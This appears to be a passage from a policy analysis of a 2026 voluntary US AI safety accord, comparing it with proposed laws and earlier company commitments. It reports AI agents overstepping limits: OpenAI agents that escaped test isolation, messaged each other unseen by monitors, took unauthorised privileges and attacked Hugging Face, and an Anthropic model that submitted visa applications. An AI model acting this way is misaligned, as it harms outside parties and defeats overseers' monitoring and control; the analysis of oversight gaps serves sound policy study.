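Mowshowitz thought the accord's wording was the reason for its modest success, while Hiscott and Hendrycks, in the newsletter, focused on explaining that wording to newcomers.

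Their approaches to politics differ too. Mowshowitz's explanation suggests that advocates should learn to talk to officials in terms officials like. The Center's advocacy arm has tried that, but the Center is also helping to put outside pressure on officials through the Team Human campaign. The campaign's organisers write that governments "won't act without seeing how much the public cares." The signing offers some support for this view, since local anger about data centres was one of the things that led Trump to negotiate.

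## Critics who wanted binding rules

Team Human's organisers want governments to slow AI down, but other critics of the accord wanted only a law that would make companies keep the promises they had just made. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, and Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive who writes about AI and geopolitics, reportedly found the accord inadequate because it doesn't compel companies to comply. Neither made his name in the AI safety movement. The public knows Walsh mainly for his campaign against autonomous weapons, and Graylin has argued for cooperation between the United States and China.

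Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, welcomed the independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Wheeler, who complained that companies could define their own oversight, is a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator. Khanna and Wheeler don't belong to the safety community either. Their objection doesn't depend on a view on whether AI could kill everyone, since people who think a product is only moderately dangerous also tend to want someone other than the manufacturer to inspect it.

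Thirteen days before the accord was signed, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and other groups sent a letter to the leaders of the Senate. The signatories included the AI safety organisations Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Future of Life Institute and FAR.AI, along with groups with wider interests, such as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. They asked Congress to let the government, rather than the companies, set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" standards. They also wanted mandatory, independent audits. They wrote that voluntary commitments were a step forward but "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

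The accord can be measured against the letter, though the letter isn't a judgment of it. The accord goes some way towards independent audits, but it doesn't make them mandatory and it leaves the standards to the companies.

The complaint that nobody can enforce the accord covers several problems, and a law could solve some without solving others. For example, Congress could make auditors answer to the government and still let companies release whatever they like.

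### Auditors the companies choose and pay

Under the accord, each company chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who wants the contract again next year has a reason not to embarrass the client. The problem may be worse in AI than elsewhere because there are so few clients. An accounting firm that loses one large client can look for others, but a firm that specialises in testing frontier models and loses OpenAI has only a handful of comparable companies left to approach, and all of them will know why it lost the contract.

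One reply is that American companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit their books, and investors still find the audits useful. But Congress regulated that relationship through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from the audit in 2000 and about $27 million from other work for the company, so a quarrel over the accounts could have cost it both. The act bars auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It makes independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, so that executives don't choose who checks their figures, and it requires the partner in charge of an audit to hand over after five years. It also set up a board to inspect audit firms and punish bad work. The accord has a similar structure but none of these protections. It doesn't settle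 whether managers or directors choose the auditor, it allows the auditor to sell the company other services, and it leaves nobody to inspect the auditors.

Most of those protections don't need a statute. The six companies could have promised that their board committees would choose the auditors and that the auditors would do no other work for the companies. These promises would have cost very little and slowed nobody down, so it is hard to blame their omission on Trump's dislike of regulation.

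Members of Congress had already considered how to keep AI auditors honest. A House draft would have had a federal centre license "independent verification organizations" to audit frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A company that failed to report a hazard its auditor had found would have faced a $1 million penalty. Licensing gives auditors a reason to be strict, because a firm that goes easy on one client risks losing the right to work for any of them. Some in the industry objected to what they saw as an "aggressive auditing regime". Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to report every year on whether the auditors remain independent of the companies. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, treats this as a lesson from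 finance.

Jay Clayton, who leads the task force carrying out the accord, may let AI companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, as Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Such an organisation could still enforce its standards. American stockbrokers have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which can fine or expel its members. But the law requires most brokers to belong to it, and a federal regulator supervises it. An AI version with voluntary membership could do little to a company that chose to leave.

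Khanna's remedy, an auditor who reports to a federal agency, would deal with the problem more directly, but it requires an agency that can resist political pressure. An Associated Press report carried by PBS News in November, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), raised doubts about this. It said that officials at the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing, which is supposed to be independent, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The administration has also praised the companies for their responsibility, and might not welcome an audit that contradicted this.

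This is a good argument for protecting the agency, for instance by giving its head a fixed term and a duty to report to Congress as well as the president, but a weaker one for the accord. An official under pressure from the White House may go easy on a company, but so may an auditor whose fee depends on the company, and the accord provides no second outside reviewer who could notice.

### Findings that stay private

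The companies have a legitimate reason for not wanting to publish the auditors' findings. A report might describe exactly how an agent got past a monitoring system, and criminals could use that description until the company fixed the fault. Software firms usually keep new flaws secret until they have a fix for the same reason. Rivals could also learn something from the report about how the company trains its models.

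That justifies keeping some details from the public for a while, but not keeping the whole report from the government. Examiners' reports on American banks are mostly confidential, yet a bank can't ignore them, because the examiners' agency can order it to change its practices. Khanna's proposal could work in much the same way. Secrecy matters less when someone with authority over the company has read the report, but under the accord only the company's directors and staff are sure to see it.

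A confidential report to an agency would still do little for public trust, which is one of the accord's stated purposes. Three-quarters of Americans thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent major damage, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll published a week before the signing and cited by The News International. People who distrust the companies are unlikely to change their minds because of an audit they can't read. A short published audit opinion would help more. It could name the auditor, state which models and systems were examined and for how long, and give the conclusion without the technical details. Financial auditors publish something similar every year. Any signatory could publish one now, and whether any does will be a fair test of how seriously they take the promise to reassure the public.

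European regulators may also get information from AI companies that American regulators don't. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 1 September the European Commission asked more than 30 AI companies for information on safety, security and copyright, using enforcement powers that had taken effect a month earlier. An American company that does business in Europe could therefore have to give the Commission documents that it is free to withhold from the US government.

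### Nobody outside the company can stop a release

If an auditor concludes that a model is dangerous, the company can still release it. David Sacks replied that security laws would punish companies for neglect. Safety advocates responded that those laws apply only after the damage has happened, according to The News International.

Sacks has a point, because the threat of punishment can change what companies do beforehand. A firm that expects to pay for a data breach has a reason to prevent it. The accord might strengthen the threat. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often consider what others in its industry do, and six of the most important AI companies have now signed a document describing these controls and audits as critical, so a signatory that never hired an auditor would have to justify that to a jury.

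But this kind of deterrence weakens as the possible damage grows. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so beyond a certain point a worse disaster costs it nothing extra. Victims also need to prove whose model did the damage, which may be difficult if a criminal used a copy or an agent hid the evidence. And if Mowshowitz is right about the worst outcomes, no court would be left to hear the case. The dispute between Sacks and the advocates over ordinary harms is partly about how well lawsuits work, but the threat of punishment afterwards is nearly useless against the catastrophes that most concern the safety community.

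In July, two months before the accord, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia compared requiring AI models to be tested before release to the safety standards for drugs and cars (Senator Warner's office, 2026). "We cannot just leave this to the goodwill of some of these tech CEOs," he said.

Warner's comparison doesn't specify how much power the testers should have. A drug company can't sell a new medicine until the regulator approves it, but lawmakers had proposed several milder arrangements for AI. Under Warner's own Secure AI Act, introduced in July, companies would have had to give the government access to frontier models but would not have needed its permission to release them. Officials also could not have ordered a company to fix the problems they found. The director of the National Security Agency would only have shared guidance to inform "voluntary vendor actions", according to the law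 firm King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. By mid-September Senate negotiators wanted to go further, by letting the government block unsafe models and by imposing a "duty of care", a general legal obligation on AI companies to avoid causing harm, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The arguments against a power to block releases are serious. Officials can be wrong about a model, and a delay does harm if the model would have helped doctors or protected networks. A president could also use the power against a company he disliked. But the government had already restricted Anthropic's models in 2026 without a law written for the purpose, so the risk of abuse exists anyway. A statute could at least require officials to give reasons and allow the company to appeal. The accord does not create a power to stop releases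 or limit the powers the government has improvised.

### What Senator Warner's bill would have added

On the day of the signing, Warner asked the Senate to pass a different, stronger bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which he and Senator Brian Schatz had introduced five days earlier. Unlike the accord, the bill would be binding. Mills reported that it would create a permanent AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department.

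| | The accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Outside supervision | An auditor or evaluator working with the company | A permanent federal board |
| Access before release | None guaranteed | Access to the model 45 days before release |
| Reports of incidents | No duty to tell anyone outside the company | Within 30 days, or 72 hours for some incidents |
| Penalty | None | Up to $250,000 per violation per day |

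The 45 days matter because testing a model and fixing the problems testers find both take time. Under the government's existing voluntary scheme, a company may submit a model the day before release or not at all. A fixed period would make it harder for a company to present officials with a finished product and a launch date. But access alone would not let anyone postpone the launch, so its value would depend on what the board could do with a bad result.

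The duty to report incidents is probably the bill's most useful addition to the accord. The four layers are good at moving news up through a company, from engineers to managers to directors, but they don't pass it to other companies, which may be running similar agents with the same weakness, or to the people whose systems the agents might enter. A board that received reports from every frontier developer could notice a pattern that no single company could see.

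Companies of this size could afford the penalty. A single violation would cost at most $7.5 million if it lasted a month and about $91 million if it lasted a year. Training a frontier model can cost much more than that, so a company in a close race might decide to pay. But because the penalty grows each day, the company would still have a reason to stop. The House draft's flat penalty of $1 million is higher than Warner's for violations of up to three days, equal at four days and lower for longer ones.

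A legal duty also has effects beyond the fine. A company's lawyers can tell its executives that skipping a report is illegal, which is more persuasive in most companies than saying it breaks a promise made at the White House. Employees who see a violation have somewhere to report it. These effects are hard to measure, but they may account for much of the difference between a rule with a modest penalty and no rule.

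The bill would not have replaced the accord. A company can hardly report an incident within 72 hours if its controls don't detect it, and a review team that checks the alarms would make the reports more reliable. A company that kept its promises under the accord would have found the bill easier to obey, so the accord is more valuable if a law eventually follows.

Warner tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that fails if any senator objects. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* that Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected. One objection is weak evidence of how the bill would have done in an ordinary vote. An objection was likely because the bill was five days old and would have created a new regulator.

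### Did the accord take pressure off Congress?

Some critics fear that a pledge can be worse than nothing, because it gives politicians an excuse not to legislate. Görgen made this argument about the accord, and the events of 29 September seem at first to support it. The president announced that the companies would police themselves, and on the same day a senator from his party blocked a bill that would have given that job to the government. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, thought the meeting seemed to show a government "listening to concerns without backing off" its view that regulation inhibits innovation. Duball likewise reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

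Senate talks on AI safety legislation were already failing before the companies signed the accord, which is evidence against the idea that the accord stopped Congress from acting. On 16 September, two reporters for the news site Semafor, Everett and Gold (2026), described the chance of legislation before the November midterms as "essentially shut" in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, though a few senators were still trying. Early on 29 September, before the companies signed, they reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that it was unclear whether senators would even manage to introduce a bill together before the election. The Senate then left Washington, and Warner expected Congress to stay away until after 3 November, so there was no vote in the next five weeks that the accord could have prevented.

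The accord could still do harm later, because a senator who opposes a bill in 2027 can say that the companies already have auditors and that Congress should wait for the results. That could take a long time. The accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish, and Stan reported that the companies set none in December either, when they agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year. But Warner said two days after the signing that he would keep pushing his bill, so the accord had evidently not persuaded him that the problem was solved.

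Defenders of the accord can use the failure in Congress to argue that if the Senate could not pass a law and the president would not support one, the choice in September was between the accord and nothing. As a claim about federal law that month, this is right, or close to it. Warner's bill, which some critics compare with the accord, could not have become law that week.

The defence fails to show that the companies could not have promised more, because a voluntary accord needs no votes in the Senate. The same six people could have signed an accord that committed the companies to publish a summary of each audit, report serious incidents to the government and finish the first audits by a set date. Some of the companies might have refused, and Trump might have found such a document less attractive. But Amodei had already committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators with far more access than the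 accord guarantees, so at least one signatory was ready to go further. No public evidence shows that anyone proposed these terms and failed to get them.

States were also passing stronger rules. California passed a law on audit standards in September, the month the accord was signed, and Illinois had already passed its own bill on audits. The accord had weaknesses, but it left state AI laws alone. The Senate draft that would have let the government block unsafe models would also have overridden those laws, as Stan reported, which complicates the choice for safety advocates in Washington. The groups behind the ARI letter had warned against giving up strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Whether the Senate draft was a good bargain depends on how often the government would use its power to block models, which nobody can know in advance.

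### The four layers and the attack on Hugging Face

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a real case for testing the accord and its alternatives. Early reports said that two of OpenAI's models had escaped, and later ones mentioned hundreds of bots. Both can be right, because a company can run many copies of one model as separate agents. The agents' messages to one another went unnoticed from May until the outage of 4 July, and the attack came after OpenAI had made repairs.

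The accord's first layer fits the early part of the story well, but OpenAI would have needed to watch for messages between agents in supposedly separate tests. It might not have thought to, since it had no particular reason to expect agents to go looking for one another. The second layer has the same limitation. A review team that only tested the existing alarms could have found them all working and still missed the messages. It would have had to ask what the alarms didn't cover.

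The external auditor's chances of finding the problem would have depended on access and timing. An auditor who read OpenAI's procedures might have approved a policy stating that the tests were isolated, while one who could search the agents' logs in June might have found the messages. The accord allows a company to hire either kind of auditor. It also allows long gaps between audits, whereas the agents built their second message board within days of losing the first.

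After the outage on 4 July, OpenAI's staff knew about the agents' unauthorised privileges, and somebody needed to decide whether training should continue. Under the accord, only the board could have overruled the executives. The fourth layer might have helped, but only if the board committee had heard about the outage and met almost immediately. In their December timetable, the companies aimed to hold one meeting of such a committee by the end of January. A committee that meets a few times a year could deal with an emergency only if it had given instructions beforehand. Any board could, for example, adopt a rule that training must stop after any serious breach until an outsider has checked the repair.

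Nobody outside OpenAI could have used the accord to force a correction. The accord did not require the company to tell the government about the outage, and the external auditor would have had no authority to suspend training. Hugging Face didn't know about the danger, so it could not have asked for protection.

Warner's bill would have done better, though perhaps not through its most prominent provision, which would have given the government access to models only 45 days before a release. These models were still in internal testing, so that access might have come too late. The bill's incident reports seem more likely to have helped. If the outage counted as an incident and the deadline ran from 4 July, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 7 July, quite possibly before the agents reached Hugging Face. A 30-day deadline would have fallen on 3 August, after the attack was over. The bill's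 usefulness in this case therefore depends on which incidents fall under the shorter deadline, a detail that hardly came up in the public argument.

The definition of an incident matters just as much. A law that counted only events causing deaths or heavy losses would have missed the outage. The FRONTIER Act includes loss of control over a model even if nobody is harmed, and *Congress moves at tech pace* reads this as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. Its author, who is not a lawyer, also thinks the bill could let the government see a lot but act only on large events. In early July, officials might therefore have known about the agents and still lacked the power to intervene.

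Two members of the House, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, proposed to supply that power within days of OpenAI's disclosure. Their AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a system capable of catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Representative Ted Lieu's office. On 4 July, an outage on OpenAI's own computers probably would not have met that standard. Officials would have had to judge, from a report at most a few days old, that agents that had so far damaged only OpenAI's systems might soon do something much worse.

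Amodei's embedded evaluators might have been better placed to make that judgement, since they would have been inside the company during the outage and could have examined the repair themselves. They would still have needed someone to alert, as the accord's auditor could alert the board committee. Under a law that combined prompt reports with emergency powers, an evaluator could also have alerted an official who could order OpenAI to stop training until it showed that the repair worked.

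## Whether AI companies kept earlier voluntary promises

Laws and emergency powers would matter less if AI companies reliably kept promises that nobody enforced. The companies have made several such promises since 2023, and researchers have checked some of them. On the whole, the companies did what took little effort and was easy for others to see, but their record is worse on promises that were vague or could slow them down.

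### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments at the Biden White House. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to report publicly on what the systems could and couldn't do. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The other commitments were to share information about risks, help outsiders report flaws, mark AI-generated content, study harms to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer. Nvidia and seven other companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Of the 2026 accord's six signatories, only xAI never joined.

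The best measurement of whether companies kept these promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outside experts attack its models to find weaknesses. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the rest.

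The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Meta scored 67% and Nvidia 50%. Apple, which had joined only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The five companies that later signed the accord averaged 71%, compared with 45% for the other eleven.

Even these figures overstate the companies' performance a little. Several companies got full scores for marking AI-generated sound and pictures because their models didn't produce any. Without the four indicators on that subject, the overall average falls to about 47%.

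The weakest area was the security of model weights, where Meta and Nvidia both scored zero. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% in their summary and 23% in their results, apparently because they gave the data company Palantir no points in the first and full marks in the second. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34%) and on testing their models by attacking them (35%).

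A few of the indicators resemble parts of the accord. All five future signatories and three other companies had brought in outside testers. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller AI company, showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, and the accord's second layer has a similar provision. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they gave the government information they hadn't made public.

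A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word, because only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. A company could have kept the others without publishing any evidence, and it had good reason to keep the details of how it protected its weights from theft secret. A high score is also limited evidence, because the researchers gave credit for a reasonable step even if the company did other things that worked against it. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but such reports are also good advertising, and the companies might have published them without any promise to the White House.

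Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments on what they had done about each one. The accord does not require this, so anyone who tries to score its signatories in 2027 will face the same difficulty.

### The frameworks promised in Seoul

The promises companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were easier to check because they required each company to publish a document by a deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI were among the first 16 organisations to sign. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gave them until the next summit, in France, to publish a safety framework stating what level of risk they considered intolerable and what they would do if a model approached it. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they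 couldn't make it safe enough.

Four more companies signed later. By November 2025, eight of the 20 had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The five accord signatories named above had all published one, so the leading American companies kept the most basic part of the promise.

The twelve published frameworks scored poorly in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which rated them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic had the highest, 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere the lowest, 8%. Many frameworks said that a company "may consider" an important step, such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate", which makes the promise hard to break and hard for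 outsiders to verify.

Stelling and colleagues also made a milder comparison than the one with nuclear power. A company that adopted the best practice already in use among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%. Most of the companies could therefore have promised much more without inventing new practices.

### How companies rewrote their frameworks

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, followed 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven companies' frameworks. Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. If those count as changes too, the share falls to slightly less than half.

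The larger revisions by companies that signed the accord varied a good deal:

| Framework revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
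| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

These counts give a small procedural promise the same weight as a promise to stop training. Zhu was also the only person who classified the changes, with help from Anthropic's Claude models. Two other Claude models classified a sample and labeled a somewhat smaller share of commitments as weakened, but still a large majority.

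Companies that published accounts of their revisions did not clearly identify 64% of the changes, and did not mention 30% even in general terms. Weakened commitments were harder to spot than strengthened ones. OpenAI, for example, had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". In its next version it kept only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and it left the change out of its list of revisions.

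xAI published no account of any of its revisions. The Seoul commitments allowed companies to change their approach, but the companies agreed to explain such changes and their reasons in public. On Zhu's evidence, xAI seems to have broken that part of its promise.

Safety experts disagreed about OpenAI's revision when it came out in April 2025. Some praised it for defining risks more clearly and emphasizing new ones more, such as models that copy themselves. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular use). He accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", Fortune (2025) reported, though he was glad it had updated the document at all.

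Anthropic caused a bigger argument in February 2026, when it dropped a promise from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023, it had said it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind. It also turned some of its stricter security standards into recommendations for the whole industry.

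Anthropic (2026) said that some of the safeguards it would need for more powerful models might be impossible without help from other companies and governments, and that less careful companies could take the lead if it paused alone. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that the old promise already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent ones. They disliked the change at first but later saw it more favourably, partly because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular public reports on risk. They also thought it better for Anthropic to retreat honestly than to maintain a promise it wouldn't have kept.

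Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, however, reported that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer believed any company's commitments. The change is also hard to reconcile with the promise Anthropic signed in Seoul, which made no exception for companies worried about their rivals. Anthropic's reasoning may be sound, but that would mean a single company's promise to stop is worth little in a close race.

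### When voluntary rules changed what companies did

Some promises did lead to costly action. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it switched on the stricter protections in May 2025. Anthropic is judging its own work, but the protections exist, and some other companies have since built similar filters.

OpenAI provides a stronger example. Its *Preparedness Framework* had promised extra safeguards during development for a model that reached a "Critical" level of capability. In August 2026, OpenAI found early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it intended to deploy and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical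 capabilities* (2026). It also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

This is what a voluntary framework is supposed to achieve, and it was expensive. But OpenAI acted only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the framework just as its models approached the highest thresholds. The new version could be stricter, but that will still be OpenAI's decision.

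California's attorney general is much more critical of OpenAI's conduct. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

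The suit relies partly on California's unfair competition law. If it succeeds, companies could face penalties for giving the public false assurances about safety, even voluntary ones. That would make promises like those in the accord somewhat riskier to break, but it would also give company lawyers a reason to keep future promises vague.

### Voluntary testing by governments

At the Bletchley Park summit in England in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three had not yet given the UK's testers access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

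The American government has since signed testing agreements with more companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024 with what is now the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that CAISI later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The new agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, and companies may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testers can use these versions to see what a model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards.

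Four of the accord's signatories had therefore agreed, months before signing it, to let an outside tester whose income doesn't depend on them do the testing. The agreements are better than the accord's third layer in that respect, but just as voluntary.

To bring in more developers, Trump's order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary framework by 1 August, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Officials would set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and decide which models were powerful enough to be covered. The government would get access to a model for up to 30 days before it went to "trusted partners", a group of early users that the government would help choose, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government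 Review of AI Models*.

A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* recounts that Trump cancelled a signing ceremony that month because he disliked the text, and said he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. The final order also ruled out any mandatory licence or permit, as the May draft had, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The scheme may be working, but officials kept the finished rules private, so outsiders can't tell how well companies have cooperated or use the scheme as evidence that voluntary testing works.

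### How published frameworks became law

Voluntary promises can be useful to lawmakers even when companies have a mixed record of keeping them. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, governments drew on all three for the Seoul commitments, which spread the practice to other companies. In 2025 California passed SB 53, which made publishing a framework a legal duty for large frontier developers. Most of the law's requirements took effect on 1 January 2026.

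California's SB 53 also added duties that the companies' frameworks had not created. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers, according to JD Supra's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. Before SB 53, a company that violated its own framework was only breaking a promise. It can now be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as one. In February 2026, a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had violated the law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026).

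The same thing happened in Europe. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which commits them to maintaining a framework and sending regulators each update within five business days. New York's RAISE Act also requires companies to publish frameworks. Anthropic says its policy and others like it helped inform all three sets of rules. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but Williams and Freund agree that the frameworks served as a foundation for the rules. SB 53 also followed the recommendations of a report on AI in California.

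However, lawmakers required companies to have a framework but let them decide most of its contents. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Under the law, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it may still weaken the framework. Zhu found that the share of changes companies failed to identify did not fall after the law began to apply, although eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect.

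Some companies now keep separate documents for their legal duties. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules, while its Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go further than those rules. Anthropic has a similar compliance document. A company with two documents can relax the voluntary one and still obey the law. The law may not last, either. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress in June 2026 would have temporarily overridden some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

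SB 53 is therefore a precedent for the accord's suggestion that its steps might one day become law. It also shows the risk that a legislature could require every developer to hire an auditor but let the developer decide what the auditor checks.

### What the record suggests about auditors and board committees

The earlier White House and Seoul promises did not include a regular outside audit or a board committee, so they are only a partial guide to the accord. Most companies' own frameworks also provided for little independent oversight. Seven of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues scored had nothing on internal audit, and the median score for governance was 20%. A company that combined its competitors' best practices could have scored 75% on governance, more than in any other area. Stelling and colleagues suggest this may be because companies can copy governance from other industries,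 whereas the science of measuring AI risks is still young.

Companies know how to hire an auditor and set up a committee, and outsiders can easily check whether they have. The leading companies have mostly kept promises of this kind, which is encouraging for the accord.

An auditor could also see things that Wang and colleagues couldn't. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes outside reviews because it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had already committed to such reviews. Anthropic's current policy provides for one every year, but only of the main procedural commitments.

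The companies' habit of rewriting their frameworks is a more serious problem. The accord's auditor checks whether controls operate as the company intended, but the company can rewrite the framework that sets out those intentions. Zhu warns that an auditor who reads only the current framework accepts every earlier weakening as the starting point. For example, a company might promise to stop training if its monitoring failed, then soften this to a promise to consider stopping. The next auditor would see that managers had considered it and find nothing wrong. A board committee could guard against this by insisting on approving every change, with the old and new wording side by side, but the accord leaves that up to each committee.

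The precedents are least reassuring about an audit that would delay a company by months. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and did so before its models reached the levels at which it expected the promise to be hardest to keep. OpenAI slowed down only after its agents had attacked another company. A good auditor would warn of danger earlier, when it was less obvious and competitors were still training. Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise was that it could not accept the consequences of stopping alone. Five other companies signed the accord with it, but none of them agreed to stop too.

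## What companies and lawmakers did after the signing

The accord's promises had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, nine weeks after the signing. That day the six companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on a first set, all falling at the end of December or January. It was too early that week to tell whether the companies would keep their promises, but OpenAI had already brought in outside evaluators, and one signatory had drafted its own bill.

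### The overseer and the task force

At the signing, Trump spoke of an overseer and a supervising committee. Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), its members include the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) helps Clayton lead it. The accord fairly clearly led to the force, since Trump was following up his own remarks about the accord.

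The task force's main assignment is a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the federal government's responsibility for them. The report is due within 120 days, in the first half of February 2027. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter and commissioned a study from the president's council of science advisers, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The study will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The accord already listed the first two as dangers, but critics thought it lacked accountability, so the February report may show whether the administration is interested in turning the four layers into rules.

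The task force has already gone further than the accord on incident reporting. An incident at Anthropic prompted its first "action", according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. By 16 October the task force was telling AI companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Without the accord, there might have been no task force to respond to the incident.

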